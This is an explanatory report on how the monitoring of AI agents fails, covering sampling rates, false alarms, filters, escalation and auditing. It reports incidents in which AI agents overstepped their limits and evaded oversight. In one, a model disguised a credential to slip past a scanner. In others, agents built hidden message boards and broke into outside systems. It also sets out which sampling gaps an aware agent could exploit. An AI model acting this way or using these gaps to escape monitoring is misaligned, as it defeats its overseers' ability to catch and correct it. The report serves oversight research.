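# How AI monitoring flags fail: missing data, false alarms, shifting conditions, gaming and dependent auditors

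## What a flag stream is and where it can fail

In AI monitoring, one AI model (the monitor) reads records of what another AI system (the monitored system) did and picks out whatever looks suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic use it on their internal agents, which write code, run experiments and operate software for hours with little supervision. The monitor's alerts make up a flag stream, which automated filters, human reviewers and sometimes outside auditors work from. Bad behaviour that never enters the stream, or that drops out along the way, will probably go unnoticed until it causes trouble somewhere else.

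A misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from those of its makers, could use its position to do damage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of an agent that sabotages research into the risks of AI. Internal agents may also work with fewer restrictions than public products. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), some can access the weights of the company's models (the numbers that make up a trained model), its production code, and the systems that start new training runs.

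People cannot monitor all this by reading it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) relays Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents at work in the company at any one time in August 2026. It also describes a single OpenAI mathematics project in which around 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them. Even the transcripts flagged as suspicious are too many for people to read. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

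### From the log to the auditor

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, described by the company in March 2026, is a useful example because its design is fairly simple. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, and examines each session after it ends. It reads the agent's tool use and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions, and looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic falls outside the monitor's coverage. Charnock and colleagues treat that figure with some caution, since a monitor can have high coverage of one category of activity and large gaps in another. The monitor grades cases by severity and sends the more serious ones to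 people. Pistillo and colleagues' reconstruction is that it examines sessions within about 30 minutes of their end, and they infer from OpenAI's reporting that between one and ten trajectories in every 100,000 went to human review.

Suppose an engineer asks one of these agents to speed up a slow script. Partway through, the agent finds a colleague's password in a settings file and uses it to access a server the task doesn't require.

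**Recording** comes first. Software around the agent logs the full run. This record, called a trajectory, contains the instructions, reasoning, tool calls (commands the agent issues to other software) and results. The use of the password takes up perhaps two lines among several thousand.

**Sampling** determines which monitor, if any, reads that record. The input is every recorded trajectory, and the output is a list of trajectories for each monitor to read. Running the strongest monitor on everything is expensive, so developers often run cheap monitors widely and save the strong ones for riskier activity. OpenAI's March design largely avoids this choice for coding agents because a strong model reads nearly everything.

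In **scoring**, the monitor reads the trajectory and rates how suspicious it is, as a probability or a severity grade. The **threshold** then determines whether that rating produces a flag. If the monitor gives the password case 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, a flag enters the stream. If the threshold were 0.8, there would be no flag, and the trajectory would stay in storage with the many records that nobody opens.

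Between the flag and a person there is usually a **second-stage filter**, an automated step that discards flags that look like false alarms. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct a generic developer's pipeline, which runs from automated flagging through filters and summaries to a human audit that examines a minority of cases in depth. The paper notes that any particular company's pipeline may differ. The filter passes on only a few of the many flags it receives, often with a summary attached. If it wrongly concludes that the engineer had supplied the password, it discards a correct flag and the case goes no further.

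In **human review**, a reviewer reads the summary or the underlying record for a surviving flag and decides whether the agent did something wrong, and how serious it was.

**Escalation** passes that judgement to someone with the authority to act, and it can fail even when people have already seen the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. In late May an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or what the agents' messages to one another meant. Their team repaired the affected service and evaluations resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

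**Response** is what the developer does next, such as stopping the run, cancelling the password or closing the hole that the agent used. Pistillo and colleagues split the delay before a remedy into the time from the act to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident they describe, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run was not killed for another two and a half hours. Most of the exposure came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have done little to shorten it.

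**Outside audit** is the last stage of the chain, though an auditor may look at any part of it. The developer grants the auditor access to records, monitors and staff, and the auditor produces findings, some of which are usually public. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues observe that METR's account of the Anthropic exercise mentions no assessment of escalation and review, which leaves the human stages of that pipeline without the outside testing that the automated stages received.

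### Before or after the act, text or activations

OpenAI's March system is an offline monitor, which reads activity that has already happened. By the time it flags the stolen password, the agent has been on the server and may have copied or deleted something. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word "control" for measures that act before or during an operation to prevent a failure, and uses "oversight" mostly for people detecting and remedying failures afterwards. On this account, oversight can prevent harm only if it connects to some control, so a flag cannot prevent harm by itself.

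A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can refuse it, but this has two drawbacks. First, its false alarms interrupt honest work, whereas an offline monitor's false alarms only waste a reviewer's time, so there is pressure to set a blocking monitor loosely. Second, it tends to judge actions one at a time, so an agent that meets a refusal can look for another way round, using steps that each pass inspection but together lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. A scanner blocked a model's attempt to use a login credential that would have exposed other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose.

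OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it unfolds. The monitor can halt the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This design falls between the offline and blocking designs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated all the misses as low severity. The result is encouraging, but the test was narrow because it used failures the designers already knew about, and a replayed model does not always repeat its original behaviour.

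Monitors also differ in what they read. A text monitor reads the trajectory, much as a person would. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. Probes cost little to run, so a developer can leave them on all the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), published a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, describes a newer system that uses probes this way for training and evaluation runs involving tools. The probes check every token the model produces and pass anything doubtful to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the order of events. The target is to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the concern looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the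 system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

That last rule makes stopping the default, so the agent no longer benefits when the reviewers are unsure. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Layering also has a weakness if the investigators look only where a probe has fired, because they cannot correct a probe that fails to fire when it should.

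### The basic measures

A table of 1,000 trajectories is enough to define the terms that people use to judge a monitor. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all trajectories that are bad, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of bad trajectories that the monitor catches, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags by mistake, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that point to something bad, 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four of the flags a reviewer sees are therefore false alarms, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless trajectory in twenty.

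Changing the threshold improves some of these measures and worsens others. With a stricter threshold, the same monitor might flag 12 of the bad cases and 8 of the harmless ones, which would raise precision to 60% and lower recall to 60%. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed case would do and how many flags the reviewers can read.

A monitor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often trajectories turn out to be bad. If it gives each of 100 trajectories a 30% chance of being bad, about 30 of them should be. A monitor can rank cases in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives a 90% chance to cases that are bad 30% of the time. Its ranking is still useful, but anyone who sets a threshold by assuming its percentages are accurate will get a different stream of flags from the one they expected.

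In real use nobody can fill in the table, because the four bad cases in the "not flagged" column look like all the others there. Developers therefore estimate recall by feeding the monitor synthetic attack transcripts, which are artificial records of harmful behaviour, and checking whether it flags them. This test measures only the monitor's recall. If the second-stage filter discards 3 of the 16 true flags and the reviewers dismiss 2 more, only 11 of the 20 bad cases lead to a response. This end-to-end recall of 55% is the figure that matters for safety. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer.

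Each stage can lose the bad case in its own way:

- Recording fails when the log omits or misstates what the agent did.
- Sampling fails when dangerous activity goes to a weak monitor or to none.
- Scoring fails when the monitor takes harmful behaviour for ordinary work, perhaps because the agent has shaped the text that the monitor reads.
- A threshold fails when the activity changes and the old cut-off lets bad cases through or buries them in false alarms.
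- A second-stage filter fails when it throws out a true flag.
- Human review fails when people have too many flags, or too little context, to judge them properly.
- Escalation fails when the finding stays with people who cannot act on it.
- Response fails when it arrives after the damage.
- Outside audit fails when the auditor depends too heavily on the developer to look hard or to speak freely.

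## Activity the monitor never sees

A monitor can only score what reaches it, so it could miss the agent that used a colleague's password even if it misjudged nothing it saw. The run may not have been logged, or the monitor may read only a sample of the traffic that left the run out. It may have read the login command without the engineer's instructions, which are what make the login improper. Or the record may sit in an archive until someone searches for a different kind of trouble, using a query that is unlikely to return it.

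Most of the public detail about these gaps comes from Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. The report was published on August 14 and covers events up to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic features heavily here partly because it has disclosed more. The figures are the company's own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from its text and did not independently check the numbers.

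### Activity nobody logged

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report for computer-security readers, describes an incident in which one Anthropic employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the company's offline monitors. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents (further agents that each take on part of a task) with their permission checks switched off. The sub-agents also ran unmonitored. People found out only because one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, the programs that people had running or waiting on the cluster.

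Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. Because there is no monitoring record, the company got no warning and cannot confirm this explanation.

Deleted jobs are also unusually easy to notice, because people see that their work is gone. If the sub-agent had copied some files or made a small change to a training script, the cluster would have looked normal the next morning and the incident might never have reached the report. Cases discovered through their damage are therefore a poor guide to how many unlogged cases exist or what they look like.

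The company now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks, but it acknowledged in the report that offline monitoring still did not reach every employee or every use of the sensitive clusters. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, the company has since extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It is unclear how much this improves coverage, and the system already covered most people when it failed to cover the employee in this incident.

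A much larger gap opened on the human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, who produced around 133 million exchanges. A single setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing reached any reviewer.

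The failure was hard to notice because one setting controlled both blocking and flagging. If only the blocking had stopped, flags would have kept arriving for conversations that the classifier should have cut short, and someone might have asked why. With both off, no flags arrived for eleven months, as would also have happened if there had been nothing to flag. But some of the people on these platforms were red-teamers, whose job is to provoke harmful answers, and a working system should have flagged them regularly. The complete absence of flags from that group would have looked odd to anyone checking for it.

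The conversations themselves survived, so Anthropic could search them later. One of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn from the affected period and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends.

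This is only partly reassuring, because reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged shows how many of its alarms were false, but not how many harmful conversations it missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but believes the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. Its previous risk report, in February, did not count the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

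### Logged but left out of the sample

Anthropic runs two offline monitors for ordinary internal use. One, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only completions, the text a model produces. The other, built on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads prompts, everything the model received before it answered. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of what each monitor covers. In the table below, a scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent, and extended thinking is Anthropic's term for chain of thought.

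| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---:|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completions only | 100% |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completions only | 5% |
| Calls from the most common coding scaffolds that might take an impactful action | Prompts and completions | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and completions | 0.2% |
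| Traffic of any kind | Prompts and completions | 0.02%, not consistently |

The Opus 4.8 monitor also reads everything that the completion-only monitor flags. The rates apply to most internal users. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring, though it logs most of that traffic.

GovAI recommends that companies report the fraction of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. A list like this one partly does that, but readers would also need the volume of each deployment to work out the fraction monitored overall. For example, a company that reads 25% of one million calls and 0.2% of another ten million reads about 2.5% of the total.

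How much protection does a given rate buy? Suppose a monitor reads a share *s* of all calls, chosen at random, and flags a bad call with probability *q* when it reads one. Any particular bad call then leads to a flag with probability *sq* and escapes with probability 1 − *sq*. If the calls are independent of one another, all *n* bad calls escape with probability (1 − *sq*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flag is what remains:

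1 − (1 − *sq*)ⁿ

At the 0.2% rate, an agent that makes 1,000 bad calls has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once if the monitor recognises half of the bad calls it reads (*sq* = 0.001). If the monitor recognises only 1% of them, perhaps because the behaviour looks like ordinary work, the chance drops to about 2%. For a 95% chance of at least one flag, the agent would have to make about 3,000 bad calls in the first case and 150,000 in the second.

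The next table keeps *q* at 50% and varies the other two quantities.

| Share of calls read | 1 bad call | 10 bad calls | 100 bad calls | 1,000 bad calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Even a small sample will probably catch an agent that misbehaves constantly. If an agent misbehaves only once, the 0.2% sampling rate gives a one in 500 chance that the sample includes that act.

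These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. If the monitor samples whole runs instead of single calls, all the bad calls in a run enter the sample together or stay out together. At a rate of 0.2%, the monitor then reads a given run with probability 0.2%, however many bad calls it contains. The agent with 1,000 bad calls in one run had a 63% chance of setting off a flag under the earlier assumption, but has at most a 0.2% chance when the monitor samples whole runs.

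The monitor's judgements of different calls may also not be independent. A monitor with an average *q* of 50% might recognise every instance of some kinds of bad behaviour and miss every instance of others. If the two groups are equally common, an agent's 1,000 bad calls, all of one kind, would set off a flag about 43% of the time at the 0.2% rate. More bad calls would push that figure towards 50% but never past it, because the monitor would still miss every call of the kinds it cannot recognise.

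Each new prompt in a long agent run usually repeats much of what went before, so a monitor that reads prompts may see an early action again in a later call. Roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent scaffolds reach the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point, according to the security commentary, even though the highest random sampling rate is 25%. The repetition in prompts is probably part of the reason. If an agent makes a bad call and then 100 more calls whose prompts include it, a monitor that samples 0.2% of calls has about an 18% chance of drawing at least one call that contains the bad action. It still has to detect that action in the middle of a long history.

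### Uniform sampling and sampling by risk

A uniform sample is good for measuring common faults. Suppose a company logs ten million agent calls a month, and its agent misreports test results in 1% of them. A 0.2% sample would contain 20,000 calls, including about 200 with misreported results. That is enough to discover the fault, estimate how common it is and check the next month whether a fix worked.

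If just one of the ten million calls copies the company's model weights to an outside server, the sample has a one in 500 chance of including it. Reading ten times as many calls would raise the chance to one in 50, at ten times the cost. A developer can tolerate missing most instances of a common fault because the ones it catches resemble the ones it misses, but this theft happens in only one call.

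A company can miss fewer severe cases by reading a larger share of the activity that could do serious harm. Anthropic, for example, reads 25% of potentially impactful coding calls and 0.2% of most other tool use. Suppose a company has one million calls and can read 10,000 of them. It identifies 20,000 calls that use powerful tools, and this group contains nine in ten of the severe bad calls. Uniform sampling would read about 1% of the severe calls. If the company instead reads 9,000 calls from the risky group and 1,000 from everything else, it covers 45% of the risky group and can expect to read about 40% of the severe calls overall, roughly forty times as many for the same amount of reading.

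The monitor now reads only about 0.1% of the other 980,000 calls, a tenth of the share it would read under uniform sampling. This matters little if the company has chosen well which calls to watch closely and the agent doesn't know which they are. But an agent that can work this out can do its damage in the other calls. According to the description that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's monitoring misses some agentic use in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict, and it can be disabled in some simple ways. When Anthropic asked several models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not mention these. This is only modestly reassuring, since a model that meant to exploit a weakness would have reason not to mention it.

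Mowshowitz suggests giving every output a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it looks. He objects in particular to treating steps without tool calls as safe, because an agent can use them to plan or to persuade its user. Anthropic's 0.02% sample already resembles this random check, although the company applies it inconsistently. At that rate, a monitor that recognises half of the bad calls it reads has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flagging any particular one. A sample this small offers almost no protection against a single act, but over many calls it can show whether the supposedly safe traffic contains more trouble than the company assumed. The company can then change which traffic it treats as safe.

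Even when no agent is scheming, a company may draw the line between monitored and unmonitored activity in the wrong place. A company that samples by risk has to decide what is risky before it reads anything, and Anthropic had left the contractors' platforms off its list of risks while 133 million exchanges passed through them.

### Read without the context

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on something outside the action, such as the user's prompt. A command that deletes every job on a cluster is correct if the user asked the agent to clear the cluster, but a serious fault if the user asked it to tidy up its own work.

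The 100% rate in Anthropic's table therefore needs careful interpretation, because it is for the monitor that doesn't read prompts. That monitor can learn about the task from the model's reasoning, which tends to restate what the user wanted, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably restate them wrongly. Sending its flags to the monitor that reads prompts helps with false alarms, because the prompt can show that the user did ask for the deletion. But a bad completion that the first monitor doesn't flag reaches the second only if random sampling picks it.

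Context can also be spread across separate requests. The security commentary describes Anthropic's plan to keep customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because each step of a hacking campaign may look harmless on its own. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. A monitor that read every request in isolation could still have missed them. Longer retention also has a downside, since some customers chose the service on the understanding that Anthropic would keep nothing.

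Some of the context a monitor needs isn't in any transcript. Whether an agent attacking a computer is doing an exercise or committing a crime may depend on how someone set up the network, and the transcript may describe that setup incorrectly.

### How four break-ins came to light

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. In four cases a model broke into the systems of real organisations instead. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company knew it was open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

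A competitor's disclosure, not routine monitoring, led Anthropic to search its records for incidents. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started its review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24, it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It notified the affected organisations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

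Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, a break-in from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the material, because it wanted to disclose quickly and had a great many transcripts to review. The search overlooked a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while assembling records for METR, which is to investigate the incidents, and a scan of the batch revealed the break-in.

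| Incident | Model | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a real company that shared a fictional target's name (four runs) | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | July 24 | Up to about 16 weeks |
| Malicious software package uploaded to a public registry | Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | July 24 | Up to about 16 weeks |
| Break-in at an unrelated company after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Internal research model | April 2026 or later | July 24 | Up to about 16 weeks |
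| Break-in at third parties after the model could not abort its task | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months |

Anthropic's July account dates only the earliest of the first three incidents, which happened in April and went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic had the records all along and found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look. The malicious package was online for roughly an hour before the registry's own security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. A monitor would have had to read the run as it happened to prevent this.

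It is doubtful that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised estimate of misalignment risk took place on traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%, as the security commentary claims. The Risk Report covers monitoring during training and evaluations in a separate subsection. The commentary itself gives the main reason for the change as a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran, and Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts of that test. Still, if a monitor had read 0.2% of the evaluation runs, its chance of reading any of the six bad runs found in July would have been about 1.2%. At 5%, the chance would have been about one in four.

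Sampling by risk might not have done much better. As Anthropic acknowledges, a test range that contains only fictional targets can seem low-risk. A company that ranked its traffic by danger could easily have placed these runs near the bottom because of the same false belief about the network that allowed the break-ins.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed each of these. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

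This is far better evidence than the July search, because every transcript in the pool went through the same first test. That test was coarse, so Anthropic had to run millions of second-stage reviews. Finding the four known incidents again adds only limited support. A scan that missed half of all such cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and people who design a scan after four incidents will naturally design it to find them. The query also limits what we can conclude, because an agent that sabotaged code inside a system it was allowed to use might never mention a public address, and the first stage would have set its transcript aside.

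A log of network traffic would have been a useful second record, because it lists outgoing connections regardless of how the prompt or the model's output describes them. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. On August 10, US Representative Greg Casar asked the company whether anyone at either firm had noticed unusual activity before July 23, including unexpected outbound traffic, and in a follow-up letter he complains that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. Neither firm knew about the misconfiguration, but someone could have noticed odd traffic without understanding it, much as a team at OpenAI saw its agents' message board in May. If nobody noticed any, the network logs were either not kept or not read.

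## Rare events and flags that say little

Even if a developer closes all these gaps, so that it logs every run and its monitor reads every trajectory with the context it needs, most of the flags could still be wrong. Serious misbehaviour seems to be rare, and every harmless trajectory is another chance for a false alarm. Anthropic's search in July found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, a rate at which even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

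### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. The chance that a randomly chosen trajectory is bad and sets off a flag is *br*, because it has to be bad and the monitor has to catch it. The chance that it is harmless and sets off a flag anyway is (1 − *b*)*f*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives precision as the bad trajectories' share of all flags:

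precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For the earlier table of 1,000 invented trajectories, *br* is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 and (1 − *b*)*f* is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. Precision is therefore 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%.

Suppose a much better monitor, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, checks 10 million trajectories, 10 of which are bad. It catches 9 of the bad ones but also flags about 10,000 of the others. So only about one in 1,100 of its flags is correct.

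Raising recall to 100% would add only one true flag to the 10,000 false ones. Lowering the false-positive rate makes much more difference:

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 9 | 500,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.00009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

For half its flags to be right, the monitor can wrongly flag only about 9 in 10 million harmless trajectories. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate was no higher than this, a developer would have to run the monitor on about 3.3 million trajectories known to be harmless without a single false alarm.

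The argument comes from computer security, where Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to software that monitors computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging a test for it. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

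Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day with ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only around 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. He concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms. Several of the detectors whose published results he checked had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although the best came close to what he required.

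He also expected the problem to persist or get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionately more intruders. This may not apply to AI agents. If a model misbehaves in a fixed share of its runs, ten times as many runs will include ten times as many bad ones, so precision stays the same, although the number of false alarms also grows tenfold.

Test results can hide this, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed agent runs, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. The paper calculates that at more realistic failure rates, with a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. *PreAct-Bench*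 (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, deals with the problem by calculating precision at a base rate chosen to resemble real use.

An error rate also means little without the unit it refers to. *Pre-Crime for Agents* (2026) tests a probe that looks for calls in which an agent leaks information. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, so a developer who stopped every episode at its first flag would stop more than half of them. If the flags had been independent, the share would have been about 69%, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes. If each of the 10 million trajectories contained 100 calls, and the 0.1% false-positive rate applied to each call independently, the monitor would flag about 9.5% of the harmless trajectories, or about 950,000 instead of 10,000.

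### How much a flag changes the odds

Low precision doesn't necessarily mean that a monitor is bad. A trajectory picked at random from the 10 million has a one in a million chance of being bad, while a flagged trajectory has a chance of about one in 1,100. The flag is probably a false alarm, but it is still very informative, because it raises the chance about 900-fold.

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a flag is. It compares how often the monitor flags a bad trajectory with how often it flags a harmless one:

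likelihood ratio of a flag = *r* / *f*

Bayes' rule is simpler when written in odds, the number of bad trajectories for each harmless one. The odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. A flag therefore raises the odds from about one to a million to about 900 to a million.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%, so its ratio is 1 and its flags are right as often as a random pick would be. A monitor that flags nothing can only be assessed on its silence, which has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*). This is also 1, because *r* and *f* are both zero. Neither monitor's output gives a reviewer any new information, even though the first has perfect recall and the second never raises a false alarm.

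The likelihood ratio describes a monitor better than precision does because it does not depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests several detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. When attacks make up 2% of the traffic, one detector has a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. By the paper's calculation, its precision falls to 0.4% when attacks make up 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is about 4 in both cases.

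However, the ratio depends on the harmless cases being monitored. The same detector flags 12% of ordinary harmless trajectories and 39% of deliberately difficult ones. If it catches 80% of attacks, as its threshold is meant to ensure, the ratio is nearly 7 for ordinary trajectories but only about 2 for difficult ones. A developer whose agents constantly do unusual work may therefore find a monitor's flags much less informative than its test scores suggest.

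Anthropic's cyber classifiers are meant to stop customers from using Claude for hacking, and a single flagged turn can end a session. Anthropic does not use them in its own cyber evaluations because they flag so much there. After the break-ins during those evaluations, the company ran three versions of the classifiers on the transcripts of the first three incidents. All three versions fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When they scored only the model's actions, each version still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the public internet.

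Anthropic correctly says that the classifiers would have caught and blocked all three incidents, but this is little evidence of how well they tell a break-in from an exercise. A harmless run opens with the same kind of instructions, so they would presumably flag that too. Their flags would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that a model has left the exercise and attacked a real company. If they had flagged all 141,006 runs in the July search, someone reading the flagged runs would have had the same one in 23,500 chance of finding a bad run as someone choosing runs at random. A flag from the same classifiers is much more informative in ordinary customer traffic, where few people ask for help with hacking.

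Making a monitor more tolerant of hacking exercises can also make it miss real break-ins. Anthropic also tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. It would have denied 66% of the actions in one incident and 55% in another, but only 7% in the third. Anthropic suggests that the third run looked unusually like a regular exercise, and that the classifier had instructions not to block those. The company's newer blocking monitors look for attempts to leave the test environment, which is much closer to what separates a break-in from an exercise. Anthropic reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. That is evidence of high recall, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often they interrupt harmless evaluations.

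Banks have a similar problem when they use simple rules to flag possible money laundering, because most of the alerts are false alarms. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared several ways of sorting such alerts. A baseline of rules and thresholds had a recall of 0.78 but a precision of 0.18, meaning that more than four in five of its flags were wrong.

The main dataset for the comparison came from *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) and was modelled on records from a Danish bank. About 17% of its alerts end in a simulated report to the authorities. If the test data had the same share, choosing alerts at random would be right about 17% of the time. The rules were right 18% of the time. They flag 78% of the suspicious alerts and roughly 73% of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio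 of about 1.07. The best system in the comparison reached a precision of 0.53 at a similar recall, which gives a ratio of about 5.5.

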